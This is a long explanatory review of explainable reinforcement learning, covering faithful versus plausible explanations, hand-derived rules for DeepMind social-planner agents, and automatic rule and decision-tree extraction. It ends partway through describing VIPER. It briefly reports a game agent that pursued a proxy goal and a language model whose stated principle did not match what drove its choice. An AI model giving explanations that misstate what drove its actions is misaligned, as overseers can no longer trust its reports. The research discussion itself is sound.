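# Explaining an AI agent's policy automatically from its learned features, compared with hand-written justifications

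## What a policy is, and what an explanation of it has to do

An AI agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn a situation into an action or a recommendation. In most modern agents, that rule is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or even billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can tell why the agent chose an action just by reading those numbers. A researcher can study the agent and write an explanation by hand, or a fixed procedure can produce one from the agent's behaviour, its estimates of future reward or the patterns inside its network. Researchers call this field explainable reinforcement learning. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way to classify them.

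### A robot at a junction

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state *s*, and picks an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's aim is a high total over the whole run, which researchers call the return. (Many agents count later rewards for less than early ones. The example below ignores this.)

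Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction in a warehouse. One route to the loading dock crosses a narrow ledge and takes two moves. The other goes around through a corridor and takes six. The robot loses 1 point for each move and gains 20 for reaching the dock. When the ledge is wet, the robot has a one in ten chance of slipping off it on the second move. If it slips, it loses 50 points and the run ends.

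A policy, π, can fix one action for each state, π(s) = a, or give each action a probability, π(a|s). Two further quantities measure how good things look under a given policy. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state *s* if it follows the policy from there on. The action value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action *a* now and follows the policy afterwards. For the robot at the junction on a wet day:

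Q(wet, corridor) = 20 − 6 = 14

Q(wet, ledge) = 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 11

The wet junction therefore has a value of 14 under a policy that takes the corridor on wet days, and 12.5 under one that chooses by coin toss. If the risk of a fall drops to one in a hundred when the ledge is dry, the ledge has a value of 17.3 and is the better route. The best policy is to take the ledge when it is dry and the corridor when the ledge is wet.

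The robot has to learn these figures. In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent keeps an estimate of each Q(s,a). After every move, it shifts the estimate for that move a little towards the reward it got plus its best estimate for the next state. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Other agents have one network, the actor, that outputs actions directly, and another, the critic, that estimates value.

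### Input features and learned features

The robot receives the state as a list of input features: whether the ledge is wet, how much charge the battery holds, and whether a warning lamp is lit. An explanation can stay at this level by naming the inputs that mattered.

Training also creates a different kind of feature inside the network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose what they learned earlier, defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes. A common working assumption is that each pattern has its own direction in the layer's activity, and that the activity on input *x* is a weighted sum of these directions, f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …, where φ is a direction and f(x) measures how strongly its pattern is present. Here, "learned feature" covers patterns that respond to the agent's upcoming action as well as to the situation.

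A learned feature can correspond to something that isn't in the agent's input. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a small network on a game in which the player drops shapes into four buckets and finds out only whether the game accepts each move. The network's input gives the position, shape, colour and size of every object, but not which of two hidden rules is in force. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a few active features out of many. One feature switched on at the beginning of episodes, when the agent sent a circle to bucket 1. Those moves succeeded about half the time, as expected of a first guess between two rules. One interpretation is that the agent was trying out one of the rules. Nobody could have arrived at that explanation from the list of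 inputs alone, but it is a person's interpretation of a pattern and could be wrong.

### One decision or the whole policy

"Why did the robot take the corridor this morning?" and "How does the robot choose its route?" call for different answers. *TREX* (2026) uses the field's usual labels, calling an explanation local if it concerns a specific decision and global if it concerns the agent's overall pattern of behaviour. Saulières adds a kind between the two, which explains a particular sequence of moves.

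Users' questions do not always fall neatly on one side. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, built a visual tool called PolicyExplainer around three questions: why the agent took an action, why it did not take some other action, and when it takes a given action. "Why" and "why not" concern a single choice, while "when" asks for a slice of the policy. ("Why not" calls for a contrastive explanation, one that sets the chosen action against a named alternative.)

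A summary of the policy and an explanation of a single decision can't replace each other. The rule "corridor when wet, ledge when dry" might fit 98 runs out of 100, but the two exceptions may be the runs somebody wants explained. "The battery was low" might correctly explain what the agent did this morning without helping to predict what it will do tomorrow.

### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

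Explaining the robot's choice means saying what produced it, whereas justifying it means saying why it is a good choice. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same distinction and notes that a justification need not describe how the decision came about.

Philosophers draw a parallel distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it even if the Chancellor is corrupt. Her motivating reason may then be that her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. The entry also allows for reasons that explain an action without favouring it or motivating anyone. This last category suits a neural network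 best, because using it doesn't assume that networks act *for* reasons.

Suppose the warehouse staff switched on a yellow lamp at the junction whenever the ledge was wet, all through the robot's training. A camera picks up a lamp more easily than a film of water, so the network learned to respond to the lamp. One wet morning the lamp is on and the robot takes the corridor. Someone writes, "It took the corridor because the ledge was wet." This is an excellent justification (14 points against 11), but it is false as an explanation of the policy, because nothing in the network responds to water. The water affected the robot's choice only by leading the staff to switch on the lamp. The error stays hidden as long as the lamp correctly signals whether the ledge is wet. If someone leaves the lamp on over a dry ledge, the robot wastes time in the corridor, and if the bulb fails on a wet day, it heads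 for the ledge.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the same situation with a real agent. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Anyone who had watched only the training levels would have written "it goes right to get the coin", which justifies the move every time but gives the wrong reason for it. The agent's actor and critic had also learned different stand-ins for the intended goal, so a reason drawn from the value estimates may not be the reason behind the action.

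Some researchers deliberately don't claim to explain how an agent decided. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed generating the account a person would give if they had done what the agent did. They grant that this account need not reflect how the agent decided, and that users who need accuracy may also need other methods. They argue that people often lack full access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, and that listeners accept these as some insight into another mind. Rationalisations are also quick to produce and easy for non-experts to read.

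The comparison with people is the weak point. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that a host who serves a vegan lunch can just tell the guests it seemed right, but people would be more doubtful of a machine that gave the same answer. The warehouse example suggests one reason for this. A colleague who says he avoids wet ledges will probably avoid the next one too, whatever he was actually thinking, while the robot won't once the bulb fails.

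### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it states what actually produced the agent's choice, and plausible to the degree that it sounds right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping the two strictly separate. They warn that a judge who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful account for a model's real reasoning may be worst off of all. Usefulness is the measured gain in what a person can do with the explanation, such as predict the agent's actions or decide when to follow it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, insist on measuring this gain because a user's reported satisfaction is an opinion and does not show that the explanation helped. They also point out that an explanation that helps a developer find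 a fault may not help an end user decide how far to trust the system.

Each property can occur without the others. The sentence about the wet ledge is plausible only. A language model supplied a real case when Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put a driving dilemma to GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. Going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model went straight and cited a principle of "not taking active measures", since the numbers were equal. With the sexes swapped, it swerved. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted the opposite. (Across 18 models, the same researchers found that explanations helped prediction more often than they hurt it.)

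An explanation can be faithful without being useful. "This action had the highest Q value" is true of a Q-learning agent whenever it follows its estimates, but the listener learns nothing from it. Knoks and Slavkovik call a similar explanation, "it maximized the reward", uninformative. That explanation would also be false for the CoinRun agent when the coin has been moved.

An explanation can be useful without convincing anyone or describing the model, as a system invented by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. The system highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's answer, but it actually highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and they perform better as a result.

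In practice, the difficult case is an explanation that is faithful and useful but sounds wrong. "It took the corridor because the lamp was lit" sounds silly to a manager, but it would lead someone to check the bulb. Most people would presumably prefer the explanation that cites the wet ledge. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

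An explanation can also be partly faithful. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so the explanation "it looks for the yellow line" was right about the colour and wrong about the shape. Researchers disagree about how to measure partial faithfulness, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

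### Four steps, and who does them

Explaining a policy takes four steps: choosing the question, extracting the content of an answer from the policy, putting that content into words, and testing the result. A person or a procedure can do each step.

| Step | A person | A procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | The manager asks why the robot avoided the ledge today | A program picks out the states where the choice of route matters most |
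| Extract the content | A researcher watches runs, varies lamp and water, and notes what changes the route | A program fits a decision tree to thousands of recorded choices |
| Put it into words | The researcher writes a sentence | A template or a language model turns a branch of the tree into a sentence |
| Test it | People read the sentence and predict the robot's next choice | A program switches the lamp and checks whether the route changes as the sentence implies |

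Actual methods mix the columns. The experiments with an AI "social planner" are near the hand-written end, since researchers inspected a trained policy and wrote its justifications themselves. In PolicyExplainer, the user picks a question from a menu fixed by the designers, and a decision tree that imitates the policy is used to find which input features lead to which action. This works only because people chose domains whose features a human can already understand. Tan and colleagues' autoencoder learned its features automatically, but people defined the concepts, such as "circle" or "bucket 1", that the researchers matched to those features. Ehsan and colleagues automated the wording with a translation network trained on sentences modelled on the remarks of 12 people who thought aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger.

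"Hand-written" and "automatic" are therefore the ends of a scale, and a method's place on it depends largely on how often a person has to step in. At the hand-written end, a researcher interprets each decision. In between, a researcher interprets each policy once and reuses the reasons for every decision that fits them. An explanation counts as automatic when people only build the method and a program then explains any new policy without their help.

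Moving along the scale towards automation saves labour, but it does not by itself make explanations more faithful. The wet ledge can be added at the wording step whether a person or a program writes the explanation. A translation network trained on the warehouse staff's remarks about wet floors would generate, without human help, the explanation that the robot took the corridor because the ledge was wet.

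## Justifications written by hand after inspecting the policy

To explain a policy by hand, a researcher records what the agent does, sorts the records until they find a pattern, and writes the pattern down as a reason. In each of two experiments at Google DeepMind, researchers trained a "social planner", an agent that sets the terms on which a group of people interact. They studied its choices, wrote its strategy down as a simple rule, and then used the rule in place of the network in games with new players and real money.

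### A planner that recommends links

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, built a game for 16 people linked in a network. In each of 15 rounds, a player either cooperates with all their neighbours or defects against all of them. Cooperating costs the player 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.1. Defecting costs nothing. A player with six neighbours, four of whom cooperate, therefore makes 0.40 by defecting and only 0.10 by cooperating, although a group where everyone cooperates does far better than one where everyone defects.

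Between rounds, the planner receives the links and each player's latest choice. It recommends adding some links and removing others, and the players can refuse. The planner is a graph neural network, which takes players and links as input. It assigns a probability to each possible recommendation and has no memory of earlier rounds. McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies from random starting points, using simulated players whose behaviour they had fitted to data from human groups. The copies learned similar policies, and the researchers chose a high-performing one to test on people.

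About 70% of players cooperated at the start. By the last round, cooperation had fallen to 42.8% in groups whose links never changed and to 57.0% in groups that got random recommendations. It ended at 61.2% under a hand-designed strategy from earlier research, which separates defectors from cooperators. With the network as planner, cooperation rose to 77.7%.

To find out what the network was doing, the researchers sorted its recommendations by what the two players in each pair had just done. Each group of 16 players had 120 pairs, so 13 groups playing 15 rounds produced 23,400 decisions.

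| Latest choices of the pair | If unlinked, recommends a link | If linked, recommends a break |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

The middle row is an average over the whole game, which makes the network look indifferent. When the researchers split it by round, they found a strategy. Early on, the network recommended many links between cooperators and defectors. Later it recommended fewer and increasingly advised breaking such links. In the first four rounds, the average defector got 1.4 recommendations per round to link with a cooperator, compared with 0.9 in the last four.

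The researchers call this approach conciliatory. Defectors ended up in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, and under the network they never earned less than cooperators on average. Earlier work had explained the success of changing links as a kind of ostracism, in which defectors lose their partners, defection stops paying, and people give it up. Someone who knew that literature could easily have written a plausible but wrong justification, such as "the planner isolates defectors so that cooperation pays".

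### Letting the rule play

The table describes the network's behaviour, but it doesn't show that this behaviour made the groups cooperate. The network might have succeeded because of something in its calculations that the table leaves out. McKee and colleagues therefore turned the pattern into a separate planner, the "encouragement" planner, which uses only the two players' latest choices and the round number. When a cooperator and a defector are linked, it recommends breaking the link with a probability of 4.8% in round 1 and 72.2% in the last round.

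They tested it on 224 new participants in 14 groups. Cooperation rose during the game, as it had under the network. The estimated difference between the two planners was only about a third of its standard error (z = −0.3), and chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

Both planners produced densely linked groups, so another possible explanation was that people simply cooperate more when they have more neighbours. The researchers built two further planners to check. One aimed to reproduce the density of the network's groups while ignoring what the players had done, and cooperation fell over the game (192 participants). The other linked people as densely as it could, and cooperation fell much faster (208 participants). Density alone therefore can't account for the result. Without these controls, "it gives defectors a chance early on" and "it connects people" would have explained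 the result equally well.

### A rule for sharing out a pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a planner that hands out money. Four players depend on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units and can't recover once it is empty. Each round, the planner offers every player a share. The player keeps some of it and returns the rest, which grows by 40% before it re-enters the pool. The researchers rewarded the planner, a neural network, for the total that players kept over 40 rounds, so it had to get them to return enough.

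The simplest planners for this game follow a formula. With R units in the pool, player i receives

eᵢ = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C

where cᵢ is what player i returned in the previous round and C is what all four returned together. The weight w runs from 0 to 1. At w = 1 everyone receives the same, whatever they returned, and people tend to free-ride until the pool is empty. Only 5% of these games reached the last round with all four players still active. At w = 0 a player's share depends entirely on what he or she returned. Anyone who returns nothing then receives nothing, has nothing to return, and is out for good. None of these games ended with all four players active. The network earned its players about 150% more than this proportional scheme, with less inequality.

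Koster and colleagues inspected the network in several ways. They plotted how unequal its offers were against the size of the pool and found more equal offers when the pool was larger. This pattern alone could reflect the players' behaviour, since offers that follow contributions also look equal when everyone contributes the same amount. A second test avoids this problem. In games with simulated players, the researchers gave the network false information about the size of the pool. The network was more punitive when the false figure was low, and made larger and more equal offers when it was high. Like switching the warehouse lamp, this test gives better evidence of what influences the network's offers than any comparison of scores.

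The researchers then kept the formula but let the weight depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

Inspecting the network suggested that equality should grow with the pool, but the exponent came from simulation. The researchers tried about a hundred values on simulated players and chose 22 because it earned the most, not because it best fitted the network's offers.

With such a high exponent, the weight stays close to zero until the pool is almost full. Suppose one player returned nothing in the last round and the other three returned equal amounts:

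| Pool | w | Offer to the player who returned nothing | Offer to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | 33.3 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 50.0 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

A player offered less than 1 unit cannot return anything, because the game only lets people return whole units. Under this formula, the player who returned nothing is offered a full unit only once the pool reaches about 169.

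The rule suspends free riders and later readmits them, although it contains no penalty and no memory beyond the previous round. For example, when the pool is full, all four players receive 50. If one returns nothing and the others each return 71%, the share that would keep the pool steady if everybody returned it, the pool drops to 150 and the free rider's next offer is 0.07. He stays excluded until the other three return about 80% of what they get, which brings the pool back to 169. The network similarly tended to cut off free riders for one to five rounds and then make them a generous offer.

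In an experiment with 40 groups per planner, the rule and the network both earned more than the proportional scheme, and their earnings did not differ significantly. The rule shared the money more equally. The researchers then trained a new network on a larger set of human games and compared it with the rule, using 80 groups for each. The new network earned more than the rule (z = 2.35), but the rule again shared the money more equally (z = 5.64). Players still preferred the rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more eager to play with it again.

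### What a matching score shows

If a rule does as well as the network, the strategy in the rule is enough to get that result in that game. McKee and colleagues present their follow-up studies as evidence of this "sufficiency". Saying that the network follows the strategy is a stronger claim, and saying that its internal calculations resemble the rule is stronger still.

Suppose the network broke exactly 72.2% of late links between cooperators and defectors. It might break each link at random with that probability, or it might always break the links of, say, players with many neighbours and always keep the rest, if the first group happened to make up 72.2% of the links. Comparing cooperation rates can't distinguish these two cases. The rule, which breaks links at random with the same probability, would agree with the network on about 60% of these links in either case (0.722² + 0.278²). In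 the first case, no explanation could do better, because even a second copy of the network would agree with the original only 60% of the time. In the second, the analyst has missed the actual reason for the network's choices.

The round number raises a similar doubt. The planner has no memory, and McKee and colleagues describe it as observing the links and the latest choices. Unless the round number is also an input, the network can't be following a rule that depends on the round. It would have to be responding to something that changes as the game goes on, such as how densely the players are linked. A table sorted by round would look much the same in either case, just as "it avoids the wet ledge" fits a robot that responds to a lamp.

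Koster and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that their rule's success demonstrates the key feature of a good mechanism, namely how the equality of offers varies with the pool. This is well supported for the rule, which differs from the proportional scheme only in its weight. For the network, the evidence is the test with false pool sizes, which shows only that the pool matters. The network also has a memory of the game so far, and it sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount. The rule would normally give such players a good share.

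Nor does a non-significant difference prove that two planners perform equally well. The network in the link game beat the older strategy of separating defectors by 5.4 standard errors. As a rough calculation, if the standard error was similar in the comparison with the encouragement rule, a true gap of 30% of that lead, in either direction, would still fit the data. To show that the two are equivalent, the researchers would have to state in advance the largest difference they were willing to ignore, and then show that the plausible range lies within it. The pool game is a warning here, because a difference in earnings did appear in the larger experiment. (It may be due to the retraining rather than the extra groups.)

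A rule can even do better than the policy it came from. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) trained a planner to share out overlapping pools among 50 simulated individuals on a network. They set each input to zero in turn to see which mattered, and found that the individuals' accumulated resources affected the allocations most. They then described the planner's allocations as a mixture of equal shares, shares proportional to contributions, and a share kept by the individual at the centre of the pool.

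Their first rule chose the mixture according to how rich the neighbourhood was. It came close to the planner's results on regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, but did badly on the other three types. The second rule also used the number of neighbours. On new networks, in runs 100 times as long as the training games, it kept cooperation high on all four types, while the planner's results got worse on two of them.

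This makes the second rule the better planner, but it is also evidence that the rule doesn't fully explain the network, because a rule that captured everything the network computes would have failed where the network did. The rule may still describe the network well under the training conditions, where Oin and colleagues fitted it.

### Why players preferred the simple rule

The two groups of players in the pool game received different information, so their ratings can't establish that people prefer a planner they can understand. Those playing under the rule read that the manager of the pool would tend to give to everyone when the pool was large, and would favour those who had returned the most when it was small. Those playing under the network read only that the manager aimed to let all players make as much money as possible. Koster and colleagues deliberately made this second message less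 informative.

The players who found the rule "easy to understand" had therefore just read an explanation of it, so their ratings may reflect the explanation more than the rule's simplicity. The rule also shared the money more equally, which alone could explain the fairness ratings. Higher total earnings can't explain the ratings in the larger experiment, since players earned less in total under the rule there. But the split was more equal, so a typical player may not have been worse off.

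A cleaner experiment would test both planners with and without a description. Players under the network could read the text written for the rule as an approximate account of what the network does. If their ratings then rose to match the rule's, the text would be the likely cause. If they also predicted the next offer better, that would be evidence that the account is useful. Neither study did this. Both used the hand-written strategy as a replacement planner, and no one playing under a network received the researchers' account of it.

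### What the manual route costs

Replacing the policy is a demanding test to run. The three follow-up studies in the link game needed 624 participants, not far short of the 768 in the main comparison. The analysts' time is harder to measure, but it was probably the larger burden. They had to know the literature on cooperation well enough to recognise a departure from ostracism, think of density as an alternative explanation, and design planners to rule it out.

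Each of these explanations describes a single trained network. In the link game, the similarity of the 30 copies suggests that the account would carry over to the others. The pool game is less reassuring, because Koster and colleagues compared their retrained network with a rule derived from the previous one, which left open whether the old account still described the new network. The same question arises after each round of training, so an organisation that updates an agent every month would need to repeat the inspection every month.

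The result also depends on what the analyst chooses to count. Sorting the link recommendations by pair type alone gave "50%" for breaking links between cooperators and defectors, which would have suggested no clear preference. Sorting them by game round as well revealed a pattern, and sorting by wealth or number of neighbours might have revealed another. McKee and colleagues had some support for their choice, because they also examined the network's internal workings and found that it tracked how cooperative each player was.

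Oin and colleagues faced the same problem when they chose the components of their mixture. Early in training, they had made their planner imitate equal sharing, proportional sharing and a version of the interpolating rule. They dropped the imitation for the second half of training, but it still makes it less surprising that equal and proportional shares later described the planner's behaviour well. They also report that the two schemes become hard to distinguish in several of the richer neighbourhoods, so the fitted weights there are weak evidence of which scheme the planner is closer to.

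The analyst's words can also add a motive. "Conciliatory" suggests a planner that wants to make peace, and Koster and colleagues write that their network makes generous offers "presumably to coax players back into the game". Neither network was trained with such an aim. Both were rewarded for the players' money, and the one in the link game was also rewarded for the quality of the recommendations. The analyst's words make the strategies easier to remember and may well describe the effect on the players, but they are guesses about why the network acted.

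A hand-written strategy also explains single decisions poorly. Suppose a player in the last round asks why she should drop a particular neighbour. Under the encouragement rule, the reason is that she cooperated, he defected, and it is late in the game. But the same reason applies to the 28% of such links that the rule leaves unchanged. If she asks why she should drop this neighbour and not another defector, the only explanation under the rule is chance. That explanation is correct for the rule, which draws at random, but it may be false for the network.

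A program that extracts rules from recorded choices would save much of this work, but someone would still have to decide which quantities the program may use.

### Language models as explainers

McKee and colleagues suggested using a language model to automate the wording, so that the planner could explain its policy to the group in ordinary language and help people understand the possible consequences of their choices. The language model would still need accurate information about the policy. If it had only the table of pair types and rounds, its explanations would have the same gaps as the table but would probably sound more convincing.

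Later work on social planners has mostly gone in other directions. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, describes building systems that are both powerful and transparent as an unsolved problem. The remedies it reports are releasing the code and data, and deliberately limiting the planner, for example by giving it no memory, so that its policy is easier to describe. They do not include using a language model to explain the planner. The network in the pool game had a memory, which made its policy harder to describe, so the researchers wrote a simpler rule.

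*LLM Economist* (2025) uses no separate explainer. Its planner, which sets taxes in a simulated economy, is a language model that reasons in words, so readers can see its stated reasons directly. This approach changes the planner rather than explaining a trained network, and the stated reasons still need testing, as GPT-5.2's answers to the driving dilemma showed. Apparently, no one has yet tested the proposal to have a language model explain a trained planner to the people in its game.

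## Summarising the agent's behaviour as rules

A program can do much of the sorting that McKee and colleagues did by hand for the link game. It takes a log of the agent's situations and actions, along with a list of properties to look for, and produces statements of the form "I do X when Y". *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents such a system, which answers questions from people who work alongside robots. It can explain both hand-coded controllers and policies learned through deep reinforcement learning.

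### From a log to a sentence

The method, autonomous policy explanation, starts with predicates, which are yes-or-no tests that a person defines in advance. For the warehouse robot, one predicate could be "the ledge is wet" and another "the battery is low", which is true when the charge is below 20%. When someone asks "When do you take the corridor?", the program collects every logged state in which the robot took the corridor and notes which combination of predicates held in each one. It then uses Boolean minimisation to find the shortest logical expression that covers these combinations.

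Suppose the robot took the corridor only when the ledge was wet, sometimes with a low battery and sometimes without. The battery then drops out:

(wet AND low) OR (wet AND NOT low) = wet

The answer changes as more combinations turn up in the log:

| Combinations in which the robot took the corridor | Shortest expression | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| wet and low; wet and not low | wet | "I take the corridor when the ledge is wet" |
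| the same, plus dry and low | wet OR low | "I take the corridor when the ledge is wet or the battery is low" |
| all four | always true | no condition to report |

The last row shows a serious weakness. The program records which combinations occurred but not how often, so a single run out of ten thousand can supply the fourth combination, for example because a pallet was blocking the dry ledge that day. The program then has no condition left, although "when the ledge is wet" would have been right almost every time.

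In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried the method on agents for two standard test games. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar, it rocks an underpowered car back and forth until the car can climb out of a valley. With each input split into "low" and "high", every combination appeared in the logs, and the method produced no explanation for either game. Finer predicates would make this less likely, but the work of minimisation grows roughly as 3ⁿ/n for n predicates, from about 5,900 for ten predicates to 174 million for twenty.

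### Keeping the common cases

Terra and colleagues replaced the exact minimisation with a summary of the most frequent cases. Their program can also set the thresholds that divide each input into levels, such as two levels ("low" and "high") or five (from "very low" to "very high"). For each input, it trains a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) to predict the agent's action from that input alone, then uses the tree's cut-off points as the thresholds.

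A language model translates the user's question into a database query and has no other role. The program then groups similar matching states into clusters. Within each cluster, it ranks the combinations of levels by frequency and keeps the most common until they cover a set share of the cluster, called the inclusion threshold. The explanation includes only properties that have the same value in every combination kept.

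For example, a cluster might contain 100 states in which the robot chose the corridor. In 80 of them the ledge was wet and the battery charged, in 15 the ledge was wet and the battery low, and in 5 the ledge was dry and the battery low.

| Inclusion threshold | States covered | Condition in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80 | the ledge is wet AND the battery is charged |
| 90% | 95 | the ledge is wet |
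| 100% | 100 | none |

At 100%, five odd cases eliminate the explanation, as in the older method. At 70%, the explanation is too specific because it includes a charged battery, which just happened to be common.

A template writes out each condition and joins the clusters with "OR". Terra and colleagues tried three language models for this step, but the models left out information and made mistakes. For an agent that adjusts mobile phone antennas, the answer to "When will you uptilt?" starts with a condition on five quantities and then gives the next condition.

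The program can also turn the text back into rules for playing the game. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, and its weight is the share of logged states meeting that condition in which the agent took that action. If the robot took the corridor in 95% of wet states, "wet, so corridor" gets 0.95 and "wet, so ledge" at most 0.05. In a new situation, the program adds up each action's weights across all matching conditions and takes the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, it uses the nearest one. The resulting policy does roughly what a reader would do if they followed the explanation literally, so its behaviour is a test of the explanation.

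### How often the rules match the agent

Researchers call a simple model built to imitate a policy a surrogate, and its fidelity is how often the two choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) gives the usual formula, for N states x that played no part in building the surrogate π̂:

fidelity = (number of states with π̂(x) = π(x)) / N

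Terra and colleagues report this share as accuracy, together with an F1 score. For each action, F1 combines how often the rules are right when they choose it with how many of the agent's uses of it they reproduce. It therefore falls when the rules neglect a rare action. The averages below cover CartPole, MountainCar, a game of landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and the antenna task:

| Levels per input | Conditions in the explanation | Conditions shared by several actions | Accuracy | F1 |
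|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8 | 2.9 | 74.7% | 59.1 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 1.3 | 78.5% | 70.4 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 76.8% | 69.9 |
| 5 | 20.3 | 0.8 | 80.2% | 75.1 |
| 6 | 21.3 | 0.6 | 79.8% | 75.1 |
| 7 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 79.4% | 74.3 |

Going from two levels to five adds about five conditions and removes most of the overlap between actions. Using more than five levels does not make the text more faithful. Accuracy changes much less than F1 because it depends mostly on getting the common actions right. In MountainCar, two-level rules matched the agent 88% of the time but had an F1 of only 61.

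In separate runs, the average F1 was 54.4 with an inclusion threshold of 70%, compared with 42.6 when the program had to cover every case. All these scores may be a little high, because Terra and colleagues measured them on the same logs they had used to derive the rules.

### When agreement and performance come apart

Matching the agent most of the time can still mean playing badly. In CartPole, two-level rules agreed with the agent in 73.2% of logged states but earned only 17.4% of the best score there. (With two possible actions, coin tossing would already agree about half the time.)

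CartPole gives a point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. If a set of rules matched the agent 99% of the time but every mismatch dropped the pole, the rules would last about 100 steps on average and earn a fifth of the points. In practice, a mismatch rarely drops the pole, because the next push can often make up for a wrong one. At 73% agreement, though, the chance of ten matches in a row is only about 4%, if mismatches are independent, so later pushes constantly have to correct earlier ones.

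Mistakes also change which states come next. The trained agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so its log contains few states with a badly tilted pole. A wrong push leads towards those states, where the rules are based on little data and another wrong push is more likely. Fidelity measured on the agent's own log hardly covers these states. Terra and colleagues blame errors in a few critical states and the limited range of behaviour that such rules can express.

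More faithful rules don't always perform better. In MountainCar, rules with five and six levels both matched the agent about 91% of the time, but the six-level rules needed nearly a fifth more steps to reach the goal. Two-level rules had a much lower F1 but took about as many steps as the five-level ones.

The antenna task shows the same thing in a more practical setting. The agent tilts the antennas of seven simulated base stations up or down by one degree, or leaves them alone, to improve signal strength and quality for 10,000 users.

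| Policy | Agreement with the network | F1 | Average reward per step (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | – | 0.554 |
| Hayes and Shah's method | 72.0% | 60.2 | 0.527 |
| New method, two levels | 70.4% | 59.3 | 0.544 |
| New method, six levels | 80.2% | 70.7 | 0.505 |

The program had adjusted the thresholds in the last two rows to reduce overlap between actions for the two-level rules and to raise F1 for the six-level rules. Terra and colleagues recommend the six-level rules for explaining the network and the two-level rules for replacing it. In the antenna task, the rules with the best score were the least faithful. This matters for the hand-written planner rules too, because the main evidence for them was that they scored about as well as the network.

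A surrogate can outperform the policy it imitates while often disagreeing with it. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to reroute power in a small simulated grid, then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves, or endpoints, to its choices. The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and earned 23% more reward than the network. It also kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. The network was not fully trained and chose its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always picks the same action in a given state. The tree's choice was among the network's top three actions 99.9% of the time, so many of the disagreements were probably between actions the network rated almost equally.

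### Training a tree on the states it reaches

Each path through a decision tree is also a rule of the form "I do X when Y". VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tackles compounding errors by letting the tree play:

1. The network plays, and the program fits a first tree to the log.
2. The tree plays, and the program records the states it gets into, including those the network would have avoided.
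3. The network supplies the action it would take in each of these states, and the program adds the results to its data.
4. The program draws a new sample in which states where mistakes are costly appear more often, and fits a new tree to it.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the program keeps the best tree.

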